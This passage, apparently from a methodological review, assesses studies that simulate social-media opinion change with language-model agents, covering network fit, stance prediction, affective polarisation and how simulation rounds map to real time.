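| Bluesky | New stance correct | 33% | 40% | 37–45% |

The agents reproduced most of the network properties better than the equation did. But on Bluesky, the equation reproduced assortativity and path length better, and random changes gave a smaller error in path length than any of the language models. The equation, as the researchers give it, has no explicit confidence threshold, so the results don't show that agents outperform a bounded-confidence model.

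The agents were much less successful at predicting opinions. There are three stance labels, so someone who knew which users had changed stance could guess their new labels correctly half of the time. The simulations also had to predict who would change, which is harder, and they got most of the changes wrong. Accuracy among all users is typically 80 to 90%, but Gu and colleagues rightly give this figure little weight, because most users never change and a model can score well by predicting that nobody will.

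The researchers also report that p = 0.03 best reproduced the Bluesky network, 0.2 the COVID-19 network and 0.5 the Ukraine network. They don't describe testing these choices on separate data. At p = 0.03, 2,000 steps replace only about 60 ties, so most of the simulated Bluesky network is unchanged from the real network it started from. A baseline that left every tie in place, like the "no change" prediction for surveys, would show how much of the match comes from the starting point.

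In the COVID-19 data, the real communities stayed clearly apart, while those simulated with GPT-4o mini moved closer together. This resembles the excess agreement that Chuang and colleagues found in small groups. Model bias may also have contributed. In a preliminary simulation without real posts, Gemini agents instructed to oppose vaccination often wrote neutral or supportive posts. Gu and colleagues therefore gave agents the users' own posts instead of numerical opinions.

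Even with real posts, an invented news report about deaths after vaccination made the average opinion more favourable to vaccines. Gu and colleagues suggest that the pro-vaccine majority defended its position more actively in response. A default stance in favour of vaccination could have had the same effect. Because the event was invented, there are no human reactions to compare with the result.

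In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) based 100 agents on Twitter users who had discussed the 2022 Italian election. They took each agent's political leaning, activity and average toxicity from the data. Over 21 simulated days, the agents discussed immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a state benefit for people in poverty. The agents formed a realistic network, but their posts still varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones.

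Composta and colleagues compared how the agents' opinions changed with a Friedkin-Johnsen model run on the same network, and found that opinions developed similarly in both. The comparison includes no data on how real people's opinions changed during the election campaign. The researchers also started some runs with no connections between agents and others with every agent connected, and varied the language model and the feed, but none of these changes made a significant difference. If contact between agents had strongly shaped their opinions, the starting network should have mattered more, although agents could form new ties and sometimes saw posts by strangers.

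The researchers' measure of activity also affects exposure. They converted tweet counts to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. If 1,000 tweets correspond to an activity of 1, ten tweets correspond to 0.35, so a hundredfold difference becomes roughly threefold. The most active users, who produce much of what others read on a real platform, may therefore have too little influence in the simulation.

### Party hostility and distance on an issue

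People may also dismiss someone's opinion because they dislike that person's party, even if the two nearly agree on the issue. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarisation, and some modellers study it in its own right, as in *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (2025).

Hostility between two parties can look like a threshold if their members' opinions differ but overlap. Suppose the members of one party hold opinions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on immigration, and those of the other hold 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Everyone listens only to members of their own party. Half of the pairs at a distance of 0.2 influence each other, as do half of those at 0.4. The two people at a distance of 0.6 belong to different parties, so they don't influence each other. A researcher who doesn't know the parties might conclude that the threshold ε lies between 0.4 and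 0.6, even though distance has no effect on who listens to whom.

Networks built from shared posts can make political camps look further apart in opinion than they are, because a user may agree with an opponent's post and still refuse to share it. A simulation can then reproduce the separation in the network by exaggerating how much the camps disagree. Researchers could test whether party affects sharing by comparing how often users share each other's posts in same-party and cross-party pairs whose views on the issue are equally far apart.

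### How long a round lasts

A simulation round has no natural length that can be matched to the dates of surveys and posts. Kozitsin points out that modellers typically don't specify whether a step stands for a day, a week or a month. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* sets one round equal to one day, from 26 April to 10 May 2025. Composta and colleagues use hourly rounds but let agents revise their opinions only at the end of each day. Moor-Smith and Carpentras run the Hegselmann-Krause model for one update between surveys that are normally two years apart. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, each user gets an average of about two turns in 2,000 steps.

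The plausibility of a simulated change depends on how much real time each round represents. If agents lose 10% of their remaining disagreement in each round, 21% is left after 15 rounds. A divided country would take about two weeks to change that much if a round represents a day, and 30 years if it represents two years.

Researchers could set the length of a round by matching a known rate of change. If 10% of people in a panel survey change their answer within a year, and 2% of agents do so in each round, a year corresponds to about five rounds. The simulation would then have to predict something else, such as how many people change in the following year or in which direction they move.

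A single conversion from simulation rounds to real time may not be enough, because opinions and ties change at different speeds. Five rounds might produce the right number of opinion changes for a year but ten times too many broken ties. The agents would then sort themselves into like-minded groups before they had much chance to influence one another.
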